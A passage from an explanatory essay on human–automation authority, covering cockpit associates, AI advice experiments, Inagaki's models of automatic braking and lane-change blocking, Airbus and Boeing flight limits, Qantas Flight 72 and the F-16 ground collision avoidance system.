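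Aircrew seem to want different arrangements for different tasks. Another paper in the workshop proceedings describes a demonstration of Britain's Mission Management Aid, a system similar to an associate. The crews immediately accepted that the system could take responsibility for managing fuel and time, but almost all of them refused to give it responsibility for the aircraft's position or electronic warfare. However, they were watching a scripted scenario and might have changed their minds after using the system.

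Delegation gives the operator more of the initiative. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman compared it to a sports team's playbook, in which the captain calls a play by name and the team works out the details. *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007) applied the idea to a soldier in charge of several unmanned vehicles. The soldier picks a mission template, such as reconnaissance or a search for roadside bombs, fills in the details that matter and leaves the rest to the automation. When the workload is light, the soldier could specify the whole plan.

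The helicopter associate inferred its crew's goals and adapted to them, whereas under delegation the operator states the goal, so the machine has less to infer. Freedy and colleagues warn that when automation adapts without the user's approval or knowledge, its unpredictability may outweigh the benefits of adapting. But delegating by calling a play takes time and attention, which operators have least of when they most need help. Freedy and colleagues presented a design without results, though they reported that earlier experiments, in which teams of robots played a simple game of capture the flag, had partly validated the concept.

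### When advice becomes leadership

Even under strict consent, where the person approves every action, the machine may be leading if its suggestions determine what the person approves. One way to measure this influence is to compare two groups that differ only in whether they receive a suggestion:

influence = share choosing the option when the machine suggests it − share choosing it without the suggestion

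The result measures how far the machine leads, but not whether it leads people well.

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) describes an experiment that allows this comparison. Thirty airline pilots replanned four flights around bad weather, ten with each of three versions of a planning program. In the first version, the pilots sketched routes on a map and the computer worked out the fuel, time and best altitudes. The second could also search for the shortest route within limits the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The third did all this and also proposed a route as soon as the problem appeared.

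On the first flight, nine of the ten pilots who received an automatic proposal chose the computer's route, compared with two of the ten who could only sketch. The proposal therefore raised the share choosing that route by 70 percentage points. Most of the sketchers passed farther north of the storm. Building their routes one leg at a time made them zoom in on the point where the shorter route turned close to the forecast storm, and some wondered whether the forecast might be wrong. Pilots who saw a finished route on a national map mostly concluded that it was fine. That route was reasonable, as were the more cautious ones.

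On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program proposed a risky route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have grown together, because it treated forecasts as certain. One of the ten sketchers chose this route, compared with three of the ten pilots who could ask the computer to search and four of the ten who received the route automatically. The 30 percentage point difference between the sketchers and the last group could be chance, because the groups were so small (Fisher's exact test gives *p* ≈ 0.30).

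The pilots who accepted the bad route had thought about their choice. Nine of the ten in the automatic group examined more than one kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups. Several of them worked out a better route to the west but rejected it solely because it had moderate turbulence near the end. They then fell back on the computer's proposal without testing it as hard, treating it as the default that alternatives had to beat. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation.

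Removing the suggestions would have caused other errors. On the second flight, four of the ten sketchers turned south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Only one of the other 20 pilots did. On the third flight, one sketcher took a detour that burned 24% more fuel than the sensible western route. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should display the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose. They add that pilots may then fixate on the routes displayed and miss a better one.

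The Army's associate used a different safeguard. When it recommended a combat position, it also showed how the position scored on nine criteria from Army doctrine. Pilots at the 1994 workshop had asked for this kind of help, which gives a person grounds for disagreeing with a recommendation.

Recent experiments with AI chatbots show larger effects, though on simpler tasks. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong, so following its advice could not be a sensible way to save effort. Participants could decline to answer any question.

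In the first of the five experiments, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In another, people without AI answered 28% of questions correctly and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100, while those with AI available answered 10% correctly and rated their confidence at 76. When the advice appeared on screen unrequested, people declined 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

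Financial incentives helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one. When participants could choose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake consulted it less often and got more answers right. But they still declined to answer far less often than people who had no AI.

These results are little guide to how often AI gives bad advice, since Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions to produce it, and newer models answered many of them correctly. Film trivia is also not much like flying. But "I don't know" is an important answer for anyone who supervises a machine, because it is when a careful person checks, waits or asks a colleague. In these experiments, merely seeing a suggestion led most people to skip that answer.

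*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) found a similar pattern, which it calls "cognitive surrender", among 1,372 people solving puzzles whose intuitive answer is often wrong. In one experiment, people who consulted a chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people solved about 46% of the puzzles alone, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. Paying people for accuracy improved their results but did not remove the pattern, and people who trusted AI more were more prone to it.

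Professional experience does not reliably protect against this either. Miller and Riley describe experiments with a simple computer game in which players could hand one of two tasks to automation. When the automation began to fail, students soon stopped using it, but more than a third of the airline pilots kept using it throughout the failures. Pilots work with automation that rarely fails, so a habit of trusting it may serve them well until the automation fails.

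### When the human's lead is mistaken

An associate that always followed its operator's lead would also follow the operator's mistakes. The right action depends on whether it follows the operator's commands, intentions or interests. These usually call for the same action, but at Nagoya they did not.

| What the machine follows | What that meant at Nagoya | What the machine needs to know | What can go wrong |
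|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Climb, because the first officer had triggered the go-around lever | Only which control somebody moved | It carries out slips |
| Intentions | Resume the landing, which both pilots were trying to do | The goal behind the crew's actions | It misreads the goal, or the goal is itself a mistake |
| Interests | Keep the aircraft flying safely, whether in a climb or a descent | What is good for the people on board, and how the situation will develop | It puts its own judgement above theirs |

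An associate with intent estimation might have done better than the A300's autopilot, because the approach plan and the pilots' repeated pushes on the column both indicated that the crew meant to land. But intentions can change quickly, as the captain's did when he gave up the landing. They can also be mistaken. In Rudisill's view, the crew would have been safer letting the go-around continue than resisting it.

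According to Zenyuh and colleagues, when a pilot's instruction conflicts with a human crew's shared goals, such as an order to fly to an unknown waypoint, the other crew members state the problem clearly and ask for confirmation. The pilot still decides, but now knows about the conflict. A machine can do the same, and asking does little harm if its inference is wrong. In *Adaptive Automation*, a research review for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) found that adaptive systems work better when they follow rules of etiquette like those of human crews.

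A machine can catch some mistakes without knowing anyone's intentions. Zenyuh and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's landing gear, which should be down on final approach. If it is still up, the machine can alert the pilot whatever the reason. They used this principle in the Hazard Monitor, a program that compares a crew's actions with what the phase of flight requires. For instance, pilots climbing through 18,000 feet over the United States must reset their altimeters to a standard pressure. The program starts checking 500 feet below that altitude and can respond more strongly if the crew has still not acted 500 feet above it.

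Rules like these work badly for a pilot who departs from normal practice on purpose, so the pilots interviewed for the Air Force programme wanted to be able to switch off error monitoring during "innovative, unconventional behavior". Honeywell tried to make associates learn from such departures. Its software analysed simulated flights in which pilots had reached a familiar goal by an unfamiliar plan, and added the plan to the associate's library. This cut the time to add a new tactic from about a week to about an hour. But the software learned from recorded flights, so the associate would still have had no matching plan the first time a pilot tried something new.

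An associate can also ask too many questions. The Mission Management Aid demonstration showed that too many messages could overload the crew, and the designers concluded that the system needed to rank its interruptions and hold some back at critical moments. The associate must also ask early enough for the pilot to answer. If the pilot answers by confirming a mistaken order, an associate that follows the human's lead can repeat the warning, but it must then carry out the order or at least not obstruct it. Obstructing the order would mean acting on its own estimate of the pilot's interests, against a decision the pilot has made twice.

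## What counts as seizing control, and when it can be justified

A machine seizes control when it starts a transfer of authority from the human to itself without the human's consent at that moment. An associate that obstructs an order its pilot has confirmed twice is seizing control. The definition excludes much ordinary automation. Power steering adds force to the driver's own turn of the wheel, so the driver keeps authority. A pilot who hands the climb to the autopilot has started the transfer, and a computer that offers to take over and waits for approval has the person's consent.

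Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, draws a related distinction between sharing and trading control in *Adaptive Automation: Sharing and Trading of Control* (2003). People and machines share control when both work on one function at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system adds a little torque to the driver's steering. They trade control when the function passes from one to the other. In these terms, a seizure is a trade that the machine starts, and Inagaki has argued since the 1990s that safety sometimes requires the machine to do so.

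### Four forms of seizure

| Form | What the person is doing | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on an omission | Nothing, although the situation calls for action | Takes the missing action | A car brakes for a driver who has not noticed the traffic slowing |
| Blocking | Something the machine classifies as dangerous | Cancels the action | A car ignores the steering wheel when the driver turns into the path of a faster car |
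| Refusing to hand back control | Trying to take over again | Stays in control | An autopilot stays on when the pilot tries to disconnect it |
| Acting by default | Not answering a question | Acts when the time for an answer runs out | A control system carries out its plan unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |

When a machine keeps control that a person is trying to take back, the person often gave it that control willingly but kept the right to take it back. The machine takes away that right. The Nagoya autopilot partly did this by staying on when the pilots pushed against it. MCAS, on the 737 MAX, acted as if the pilots had failed to do something, and did so again each time they corrected it.

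Acting by default, as in management by exception, is the least obvious way for a machine to seize control, because the human first gets a chance to object. But Inagaki holds that level 6 on the ten-level scale, where the machine acts unless the human vetoes it within a set time, already violates the principle of final human authority.

A timed veto can still be the most efficient arrangement. Inagaki and two colleagues simulated the emergency procedure for a burst steam generator tube in a nuclear plant at three levels of automation. The timed veto gave the shortest average completion time. Letting the computer act and then report (level 7) put the least mental load on the operator. Requiring approval for each action (level 5) was not the best on either measure.

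Laboratory experiments have had mixed results on whether the person or the computer should start a transfer of control. In one that Inagaki reviews, people managed several tasks more efficiently when they decided for themselves when to call on automation. In another, the computer's timing was better when the workload could jump unexpectedly. Tired participants were also less likely to switch on automation when they were supposed to. The engineer William Rouse had suggested a reason in 1988: anyone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor a helper could probably do the task with little help.

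### Permission given in advance

One way to reconcile such help with human authority is to get permission beforehand. The classic example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens even though their song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. He also told them to tie him tighter if he begged to be released, and they did so when he begged.

By the definition above, the crew's refusal is the human equivalent of a seizure, because Ulysses did not consent at that moment, even though he had ordered it earlier. Pre-authorised intervention is therefore still a seizure, but the permission can help to justify it. How much it helps depends on the quality of the permission. Ulysses's was unusually good because he gave it himself, knew which danger was coming, and had a specific reason to trust his earlier judgement over his later one. The arrangement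 would also end once the ship had passed the island.

A pilot who authorises an associate's tasks before a mission comes fairly close to this standard. A driver whose car can brake by itself may never have read about the feature in the manual, and someone who borrows the car may not know it exists. Regulators and manufacturers gave permission on their behalf. That may be reasonable, but it has to be justified by the system's results, because the person who loses authority never agreed to it.

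Permission can also be too broad. In one mode, the Aegis combat system, which defends warships, automatically prepares to fire, but an operator must press the button. In its fully automated mode, it fires without the operator, because the operator might be too slow. Unlike Ulysses, who knew which song he would hear, anyone who approves that mode in advance approves shots at targets that nobody has seen yet.

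Inagaki (2005) argues in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that automation may act to keep a system safe without a direct order if the operator "approved beforehand such automatic life-saving actions". His example is a Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots had extended the speed brakes, panels that help an aircraft descend, and then strayed into the mountains at night. When the ground-proximity warning sounded, they pulled up and applied maximum thrust but forgot to retract the speed brakes, and the plane hit a mountain.

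Inagaki finds it almost impossible to imagine a pilot wanting speed brakes and maximum thrust at once. A mechanism that retracted the brakes would have moved a control without an order, but the pilots would hardly have objected, because it would have served their latest intention.

Advance permission is easiest to rely on in cases like Cali, where the person has overlooked something and nothing they are doing contradicts the permission. When a machine blocks a deliberate action, the permission conflicts with what the person is deciding now, so anyone relying on it needs a reason to prefer the earlier decision. Ulysses had one, because he knew the song would destroy his judgement. A driver turning towards a car in the blind spot has sound judgement but doesn't know the car is there, so a warning may be enough if there is time.

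### A model of automatic braking

Whether a driver has time to respond to a warning, and whether they will heed it, are matters of probability. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) built a model to compare machines that warn with machines that act. They aimed to show that seizing control can be indispensable even in a design that generally puts the human in command.

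In the braking case, the vehicle ahead may slow sharply. The computer first judges whether the traffic situation is safe. If it judges the situation unsafe, it checks whether the driver is braking. If it detects no braking, it either sounds a warning or applies the brakes. Either judgement can be wrong. In the model, the two judgements fail independently, and the warning and the brakes always work.

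Five probabilities describe the system:

- *d*: the computer recognises an unsafe situation
- *r*: it correctly registers that the driver is not braking
- *m*: it misses braking that the driver is already doing
- *f*: it mistakes a safe situation for an unsafe one
- *h*: the driver responds to a warning in time

| Actual situation | Result | Probability with a warning | Probability with automatic braking |
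|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, driver not braking | The system prevents a crash | *d* × *r* × *h* | *d* × *r* |
| Unsafe, driver already braking | Unnecessary intervention | *d* × *m* | *d* × *m* |
| Safe, driver not braking | False intervention | *f* × *r* | *f* × *r* |

Automatic braking prevents more crashes than a warning unless every driver responds to every warning, because it doesn't depend on the driver's response. Suppose the computer detects 98% of unsafe situations and recognizes 99% of drivers who are not braking, and drivers heed 80% of warnings. A warning then prevents 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.8, or about 78%, of the crashes that would otherwise happen. Automatic braking prevents 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%.

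The two systems make errors equally often, but the consequences differ. If the driver is already braking, an extra warning is annoying, and extra braking may just feel a little stronger than expected. That error should be rare, since a car can easily detect whether its driver is pressing the brake pedal. False interventions are more serious. A false warning can make the driver distrust the system, while false braking on a clear road can cause a rear-end collision.

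### How rare emergencies change the result

All of these probabilities are conditional, so each applies only once a certain kind of situation has arisen. Inagaki and Sheridan do not include how often each kind arises. This omission matters a great deal because emergencies are rare, while a computer that monitors the road has very many chances to intervene when it shouldn't.

Suppose that one situation in 100,000 is an emergency with an inattentive driver, that the rest are safe, and that the computer misclassifies one safe situation in 1,000 as unsafe. For each emergency there will be about 99 false interventions (99,999 × 0.001 × 0.99). The car's automatic braking will be justified only about 1% of the time, even though the computer detects 98% of emergencies.

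Per emergency, automatic braking prevents about 0.19 more crashes than a warning does, at the price of 99 false brakings instead of 99 false warnings. If *e* is the share of situations that are emergencies, braking is better only when

crash harm ÷ extra harm of a false braking > ((1 − *e*) × *f*) ÷ (*e* × *d* × (1 − *h*))

The "extra harm" is how much worse a false braking is than a false warning. With these figures, the right-hand side is about 510, so automatic braking is the better choice only if a crash is more than about 510 times as bad as the extra harm. If false braking only jolts the passengers, automatic braking easily meets this condition. But if one false braking in 500 caused a crash as bad as those the system prevents, and false warnings were harmless, the warning would be slightly better.

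The probability that the computer reads the driver correctly, *r*, does not affect the comparison, because it changes crashes prevented and false interventions equally. Better sensing of the road would lower the threshold from 510 to 51 if the computer misjudged one safe situation in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000. Better warnings would raise the threshold to about 2,040 if drivers heeded 95% of them, because automatic braking would have fewer crashes left to prevent.

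Inagaki and Sheridan note that a computer makes fewer false judgements if it gathers information for as long as possible, but that a late warning leaves the driver less time to react. This suggests that the system should warn the driver early, then wait to brake until late, and only if the driver has not responded.

If waiting reduces false judgements to one in 10,000, and the late check still catches every emergency in which the driver ignored the warning, adding automatic braking to the early warning causes about 10 false brakings per emergency. The braking is then worth adding if a crash is more than about 51 times as bad as a false braking. *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding* (Inagaki, 2008) describes a driver-assistance system with this kind of sequence, which first helps the driver understand the situation, then warns, and takes control only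 if the danger continues or little time is left.

### Blocking a lane change

In the second case that Inagaki and Sheridan model, a driver is about to move into a lane where a faster vehicle is approaching from behind. Here the computer first looks for signs that the driver is changing lanes, and only then checks whether the lane is safe. It can respond with a warning, soft protection, or hard protection. Soft protection makes the steering wheel slightly stiffer, but the driver can overcome it with more force. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while, and the driver cannot override it.

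In the table below, *d* is again the probability of recognising an unsafe situation, and *f* that of mistaking a safe one for unsafe. The computer detects a real lane change with probability *a* and wrongly infers one with probability *g*. The driver abandons the manoeuvre with probability *w* after a warning and *s* after feeling the wheel stiffen.

| Actual situation | Result | Warning | Soft protection | Hard protection |
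|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver changing lanes, lane unsafe | The system prevents a crash | *a* × *d* × *w* | *a* × *d* × *s* | *a* × *d* |
| Driver changing lanes, lane safe | Wrong intervention | *a* × *f* | *a* × *f* | *a* × *f* |
| Driver staying in lane, next lane safe | Unnecessary intervention | *g* × *f* | *g* × *f* | *g* × *f* |
| Driver staying in lane, next lane unsafe | Unnecessary intervention | *g* × *d* | *g* × *d* | *g* × *d* |

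Hard protection again prevents crashes most effectively, and all three systems make mistakes at the same rate. An unnecessary warning will annoy a driver who is staying in lane, but unnecessary protection may go unnoticed unless the system also sounds an alert, because a driver who isn't turning the wheel can't feel that it has stiffened.

Detecting a lane change early enough is harder than detecting a foot on the brake, because the computer has to infer what the driver intends. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* describes a method that counts glances at the side mirror, which become much more frequent about 10 seconds before a lane change. The method treats four or more glances as strong intent. But a driver may look several times and decide to stay in the lane, so *g* may not be negligible.

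Inagaki and Sheridan also expect *f* to be hard to reduce. Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and no single threshold will suit drivers with different skills and attitudes to risk.

The base rate is more favourable than for braking because the computer intervenes mainly when it detects an apparent lane change. Suppose that one lane change in 1,000 would be dangerous, and that the computer again wrongly classifies one safe situation in 1,000 as dangerous. Among real lane changes, there will be about one wrong intervention for every dangerous lane change. If 90% of drivers stop changing lanes in response to soft protection, hard protection is better when a crash is more than about ten times as bad as the extra harm of a wrong hard block.

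A wrong block can do serious harm, so this test is harder than it sounds. Inagaki and Sheridan describe the result of a wrong block as a lost chance to change lanes, but the driver might be swerving around a fallen load that the computer has not detected. If more than about one in ten wrong blocks caused a crash that the driver could have avoided under soft protection, hard protection would lose its advantage.

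Under soft protection, a driver can still prevail by pushing harder, so it is not quite a seizure of control. Inagaki and Sheridan present it as a way to let the machine take authority and the human take it back. They suggest the same arrangement might solve the problem of false automatic braking.

### What drivers accept

Drivers may reject a system that would make them safer. Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, tested ten students, aged 21 to 24, in a moving simulator. The students drove on a motorway at about 80 km/h while doing mental arithmetic, which was meant to reduce their awareness of the traffic. Each driver faced each danger twice under each condition.

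| Danger | Crashes without help | Crashes with a spoken warning | Crashes when the machine acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver must change lanes while a faster car is in the blind spot | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 (hard protection) |
| A car cuts in ahead and brakes hard | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 (automatic braking) |

The drivers accepted automatic braking about as readily as a warning. They found hard protection significantly less acceptable than a warning (*p* = 0.018), although they rated the two as similarly effective. Inagaki and Itoh concluded that a warning was preferable for the lane change and automatic braking was preferable when another car cut in.

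The experiment had only ten drivers, and all of them drove without help first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The three crashes under hard protection are also puzzling, because in the model an error-free machine with hard protection prevents every crash.

Inagaki and Sheridan conjectured from this research that people can accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. This fits the difference between the two kinds of advance permission, since blocking contradicts a decision the driver has made and automatic braking does not.

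The experiments also assumed a computer that made no errors. Drivers therefore never experienced false braking, and might accept automatic braking less readily if it braked falsely 99 times for every real emergency, as in the example above. Their resistance to blocking is more striking because they disliked it even when the computer never misjudged the traffic.

Surprise may explain part of the resistance. *Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared the same three conditions and found that drivers accepted a system that intervened on its own as long as it could not surprise them. Inagaki had earlier proposed an extra level of automation, 6.5, for emergencies. At this level, the machine tells the person what it is about to do and then does it, without giving them a chance to veto it.

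Soft protection requires the driver to understand more. Itoh reports a simulator test of four lane-change situations, with ten runs of each. There were 18 crashes in the 40 runs without help, 4 with a warning and 2 with soft protection. The situations differed a great deal, and in the most dangerous one, all ten runs without help ended in a crash, compared with four with a warning and none with soft protection.

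Both crashes with soft protection happened when a second car was visible in the mirror behind the hidden one. Itoh suggests that the driver felt the wheel stiffen but thought the system was reacting to the visible car. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) likewise concluded that incorrect reasoning under uncertainty can make soft protection less effective, and that warnings sometimes fail too.

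Later evidence weakens the claim that drivers dislike being blocked. In another simulator experiment, *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) found that hard protection prevented more collisions than soft protection and that drivers accepted it as readily as soft protection or a warning. Drivers' resistance to blocking may therefore depend on how the system blocks them.

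Drivers may also accept these systems too readily and stop paying attention. When Itoh wrote, Japan allowed automatic braking to soften a crash but not to avoid one, partly for this reason. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, doubts that emergency braking would have this effect. It acts for only a few seconds, too briefly for the driver to use the time for anything else. If it failed, the driver would have no time to step in, so drivers who relied on it would risk their lives for almost no benefit.

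But a driver who relies on automatic brakes could benefit long before they act, by spending more of the journey looking at a phone. Warnings can change habits too. Itoh reports that some drivers who received early collision alarms began to wait for the alarm before braking, and braked much later when it failed to sound.

Timing the alarm to each driver's usual braking point seemed to leave drivers' habits unchanged, but it prevented fewer crashes than an early alarm. When the car ahead braked hardest, drivers crashed in 10 of 200 cases without an alarm, 3 with the personalised alarm and none with the early one. Warnings can also make drivers dependent, so the risk of dependence is not in itself a reason to prefer warnings to automatic braking.

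### The rejected takeoff

Professional pilots face a similar problem when something goes wrong on the runway. Inagaki analysed it in several papers from 1997 on, including the one behind the FAA's time exception.

The standard rule for an engine failure during takeoff depends on V1, the takeoff decision speed, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop. At V1 or above, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what it means, decide, and start to slow the aircraft. An airliner moving at 75 metres a second covers 150 metres of runway in two seconds.

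Inagaki's model compares the expected losses when the pilot decides how to respond to an engine-failure alert and when the computer decides. The alert may be false, and the pilot may hesitate or may misread the situation because a blown tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. The loss from a wrong or late decision varies with the circumstances.

The model shows that the pilot should have authority in some situations and the computer in others. The pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, because there is still plenty of runway left if the pilot hesitates. The computer should decide when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate because it is unclear whether the engine has failed. A delay at that point can leave too little runway to stop safely. Between these speeds, the better choice depends on the situation.

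Inagaki also found that pilots could keep authority throughout only if designers changed the display. An "engine failure" message means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. A display could show "Go" or "Abort" instead. Inagaki and two colleagues then tested improved displays in an experiment, and found that decisions were less accurate with the displays alone than when authority could move between person and computer. A pilot with only a second to obey the word "Abort" would keep formal authority but would be following the machine's lead.

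The analysis covers only engine failures, which cause a minority of these accidents. AIN (2015), an aviation news outlet, describes a review of about 430 million takeoffs between 1958 and 2003. Pilots aborted 143,000 of them, and 97 of those ended in fatal accidents or serious damage to the aircraft. Of the 97, 21% involved engine failure. A computer with authority over the whole decision to abort would also need to recognise the other reasons to stop.

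In an engine failure, a computer that enforced the V1 rule would be acting much like the crew who tied up Ulysses. Before they start the takeoff, pilots know the rule and why they shouldn't reconsider it at high speed, and the computer would hold them to it for only a few seconds. At Denver, though, the alarm was a stall warning, so a commitment to continue after an engine failure would not have determined what the crew or a computer should do.

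## Aircraft and cars that take control in emergencies

Airliners, fighter jets, light aircraft and cars already have systems that take control from a person, or refuse part of a command, without asking at that moment. The strong reading of the rule against seizing control would prohibit all of these systems. Their service records can test that reading in ways the simulator experiments could not, because in real use sensors fail and people sometimes have good reasons for actions that look like mistakes.

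### Airbus's hard limits and Boeing's soft ones

Airbus's modern airliners and Boeing's 777 are fly-by-wire, which means that computers move the control surfaces in response to how the pilot moves a sidestick or control wheel. The table compares Airbus's hard limits with the 777's soft ones.

| What the pilot does | Airbus A320 and A330, in normal operation | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls steeply | Bank stops at 67 degrees and falls back to 33 when the pilot releases the stick | Beyond about 35 degrees the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can hold a steeper bank |
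| Pulls up at low speed | Full back stick gives the largest angle of attack the software allows, just short of a stall | The column gets heavier, but the pilot can pull into a stall |
| Pulls up hard at high speed | The load stops at 2.5 times gravity (2.5 g) with the flaps in | The column gets heavier as the load rises, with no fixed limit |
| Wants to go beyond the limit | Must turn off flight control computers | Uses more force |

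Airbus argues that hard limits let a pilot use the aircraft's full performance. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick fully back and get close to the best climb available, without having to judge how near the stall is. Boeing lets pilots exceed limits because it holds that the pilot is the final authority and may need to do so for a reason no designer foresaw. Regulators require an airliner's structure to survive one and a half times its limit load, or about 3.75 g, so a hard limit of 2.5 g keeps the pilot from using some of that strength.

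The China Airlines 747 that Billings used as an example of an uninvolved crew is also the usual example in this dispute. In 1985 the crew lost control and the aircraft fell about 30,000 feet. The pilots pulled out of the dive at around 5 g, which bent the wings, and landed safely. A hard limit might have made that recovery impossible, but it might also have stopped the aircraft from rolling over, so both sides can cite the case.

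The 2009 landing of an Airbus A320 on the Hudson River is just as hard to classify. The NTSB found that envelope protection let the captain pull the sidestick fully back without any danger of stalling. It also found that the software held the nose slightly lower than he commanded in the last seconds before the aircraft hit the water.

Accident statistics cannot show which design is safer either. Suppose one flight in 10 million ends in a fatal accident, and the type of limit matters in a tenth of those accidents. If hard limits halved that tenth, a billion flights with each design would produce about ten such accidents with soft limits and five with hard ones. A difference that small could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.30), and a billion flights is more than 25 years of the world's airline traffic at recent levels. The two makers' cockpits also differ in other ways that could affect safety. For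 example, Airbus pilots cannot feel each other's control inputs, as was the case on Air France 447.

According to Airbus's own accident reviews, airliners with envelope protection have had roughly three quarters fewer loss-of-control accidents per flight than the previous generation. But Airbus includes the 777 and 787, which have soft limits, in the protected group, so the comparison supports having limits but doesn't show whether hard or soft ones are better. The 737 MAX accidents are not evidence against soft limits, because MCAS moved the stabiliser by itself instead of resisting the pilot.

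US regulators have not chosen between the two designs. The airworthiness rule, quoted in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), requires equipment to let the crew "intervene in a manner appropriate to the task", which allows either design.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its protection software pushed the nose down twice, although the aircraft was flying normally. In the first dive, the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and the aircraft lost 650 feet. People who were standing or not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its final report in 2011.

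The fault began when one of three units that measure airspeed, altitude and angle of attack started sending brief false spikes, some of which indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. The flight control computers compared the three units, and if one reading suddenly departed from the others, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers treated it as valid data. They then lowered the nose to escape a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling.

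The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond at first. The computers soon discarded the false value and the aircraft responded, but people were already hurt. The captain did not have enough time to override the computers and prevent the injuries, so the only real protection would have been software that did not act on bad data.

The crew could not tell what had caused the dive, and less than three minutes later there was a second, smaller one. They had no procedure for the fault and flew by hand to an airfield at Learmonth with false warnings still sounding. Crews often face faults they have no procedure for. Neogi and colleagues report that equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of major incidents that pilots kept from becoming catastrophes, and that in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction.

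Airbus rewrote the algorithm. The Bureau knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, which is a very low rate of harmful false activations. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how many stalls the same software has prevented. Nobody has counted those, because a prevented stall usually looks like an ordinary flight.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

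The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) goes further than Airbus's limits by briefly taking over the whole aircraft. It is meant to keep pilots from flying undamaged fighters into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot may have passed out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or become fixed on a target.

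Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out how the system predicts a crash:

1. It takes the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from the navigation equipment.
2. It calculates the path of an automatic recovery, which consists of a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5-g pull and a climb. The calculation allows for the aircraft's weight, configuration and available thrust.
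3. It scans a digital map of the terrain ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance.
4. It compares the recovery path with this profile, with a margin for errors in both.
5. When the recovery can wait no longer, it checks its own data once more and flies the manoeuvre.

The system therefore checks whether it could wait and still recover the aircraft. A pilot can dive steeply at a hillside without triggering it, as long as a 5-g recovery would clear the ground.

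Fighter pilots, who fly low and dive at the ground as part of the job, can tolerate the system because it waits until the last moment to act. A fighter in a 60-degree dive at 600 mph loses about 760 feet a second. To give the pilot three seconds to react, a warning would have to sound some 2,300 feet above the point where an automatic recovery starts, and pilots often have good reason to fly between those heights. The warning would be false so often that they would learn to ignore it. As Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* explains, waiting avoids the false alarms but leaves far too little time for a person to understand the danger and recover, so the machine has to act. A paper on the system's development, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, also argues that reducing accidents much further will require systems that take control as well as warn.

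*Point of Recovery* (Shapiro, 2016) lists the designers' three requirements in order of priority. The first is to do no harm, which means the system must not endanger the aircraft or pilot or exceed the limits of either. The second is not to interfere with low flying, weapons attacks, combat manoeuvres or close formation. The third is to prevent collisions.

Because preventing crashes ranks last, the software should stay passive if it cannot trust its data, even though the pilot may then crash. Qantas 72 supports that choice, since it showed that a machine with this much authority can create an emergency on a normal flight. The second priority is there because pilots would switch off a system that spoiled their attacks. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* still estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, so the ranking seems to sacrifice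 little protection.

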